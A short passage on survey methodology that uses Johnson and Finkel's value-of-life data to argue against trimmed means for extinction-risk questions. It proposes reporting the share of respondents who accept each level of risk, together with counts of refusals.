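In one group of 168 people in Johnson and Finkel's data, the median value of a life was $4 and the mean was $13.3 billion. After they removed people who failed both attention checks, implausible values, and the top and bottom 5% of the rest, 50 people remained, with a median of about $228,000 and a mean of $13.8 million. Johnson and Finkel asked whether such trimming disenfranchises people whose answers look bizarre.

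They preferred a trimmed mean because a government that pays for a safety rule collects the average payment multiplied by the number of people. That argument does not apply to extinction risk, because nobody can impose the risk only on people who would accept a lot of it and spare those who would accept none. In the invented example, eight of the ten people would reject the programme at the mean risk of 6.2%.

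Reporting the share who would accept each level of risk is more informative: 70% at 1 in a million, 50% at 1 in 1,000, 40% at 1%, 20% at 10% and 10% at 50%. The researchers should also report the number of refusals of each kind and how the shares change when they leave out protests and misunderstandings.
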